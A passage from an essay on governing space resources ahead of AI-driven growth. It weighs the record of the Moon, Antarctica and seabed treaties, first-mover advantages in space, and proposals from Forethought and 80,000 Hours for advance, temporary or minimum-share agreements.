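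The promise not to claim territory was the easiest to get and has lasted best. No country has claimed part of the Moon or made a new claim in Antarctica under these treaties. Even NOAA, in the statement that Alberts and Alegría quote, doesn't claim the seabed as American territory. It defends seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, to be exercised with "reasonable regard" for other states. This record supports the case for a thin framework. But a ban on owning the seabed helps a poor country less if others can still take the metal and keep the money.

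Three cases are also too few to prove much, and they aren't fully independent. In 1960, President Eisenhower cited the Antarctic Treaty as a model for space, and the Moon Agreement took its central idea from the seabed talks. The same two superpowers dominated most of the negotiations, and both had nuclear weapons and good reasons to avoid a pointless quarrel. All three cases might have gone differently if one country had been far ahead.

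The treaties also didn't offer the kind of gain Drexler has in mind. Seabed nickel would have made some companies rich, but it wouldn't have made everyone a thousand times richer. A government that turned down a share of nickel royalties might accept a share of a gain that large. The treaties don't rule that out, but they show how hard it is to agree on shares even when the sums are small.

### Whoever gets there first

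Several writers want to settle the rules for space before AI makes it valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons for urgency, the first of which concerns the solar system. Earth catches about two-billionths of the Sun's light, so industry in space could grow far larger than industry on Earth. A country with a temporary technological lead could use it to take resources that would keep it ahead permanently. The paper compares this to Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still draws much of its strength from that land.

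A leader in space could do this without attacking anyone, and perhaps without making anyone poorer. Suppose two countries both double their holdings in space every year until nothing is left to claim. A one-year head start gives the leader 67% of the total. A three-year head start gives it 89%, nearly the share that A tries to take in Drexler's model, and a five-year head start gives it 97%. A's fear of losing the growth in a war doesn't apply here, because there is no war unless the follower starts one.

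The second reason concerns other stars. The paper calculates that launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. It also argues that star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack. Easy defence may help a deal hold on Earth, but among the stars it would also protect whoever arrived first, so the first division could be permanent even if people with different values might have preferred another bargain.

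The paper proposes making strong international agreements far enough in advance. If taking everything clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. This is probably the most useful thing such a treaty could do. Its members would need to know what counted as a breach, and to have agreed to respond, before the leader's doublings put it too far ahead to stop. Investigating a possible breach can take a long time. On the seabed, the Authority spent more than a year investigating whether a company had broken its contract by applying elsewhere.

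Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that governments could ban certain uses of space resources, or require approval from many countries before anyone claims them. These rules could take effect only when an AI-driven boom began, or when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Any new space law could also include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and the essay suggests this clause might meet little resistance today.

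The record supports this last point, since governments signed most readily when the prospect seemed remote. But the same remoteness makes it hard to get their attention. According to the essay, the relevant parties don't discuss such proposals seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is almost impossible. The essay predicts that they will start to take them seriously perhaps only a few years before widespread settlement begins. By then they may have a good idea who will win, and the likely winner will have the least reason to share.

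The essay also suggests making early agreements openly temporary, because nobody yet knows the right way to divide space. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders began with interim terms, reopened negotiations after five years and had permanent terms in force four years after that. The limited commitment helped persuade other countries to join a US-led project. But nine years is too slow if the scramble for space takes three. A country that expects to pull ahead could also sign the interim terms and wait for them to expire.

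80,000 Hours' *Space governance* doubts that delay alone will work, because delay may require more agreement between countries than they can reach. It favors deciding in advance how to allocate property in space or resolve disputes over it. This would avoid the mistake countries made with the seabed, when they agreed to share it first and then argued about the shares for decades. Governments would also have to answer questions they have never faced. Forethought asks whether every living person should get an equal share, what future generations and digital people should get, and how much to leave as nature reserves, and admits it has no good answers.

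Without any agreement, it expects a rule of "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to take a resource keeps it indefinitely. Governments might find it easier to agree on a minimum share for everyone than on a complete division. Guaranteeing latecomers 10% would be a small sacrifice for a leader with limited wants, and it would leave the harder questions for later. But a leader who wanted every star would see it as giving up a tenth of everything, and the offer would have to reach that leader before the probes were ready to launch.
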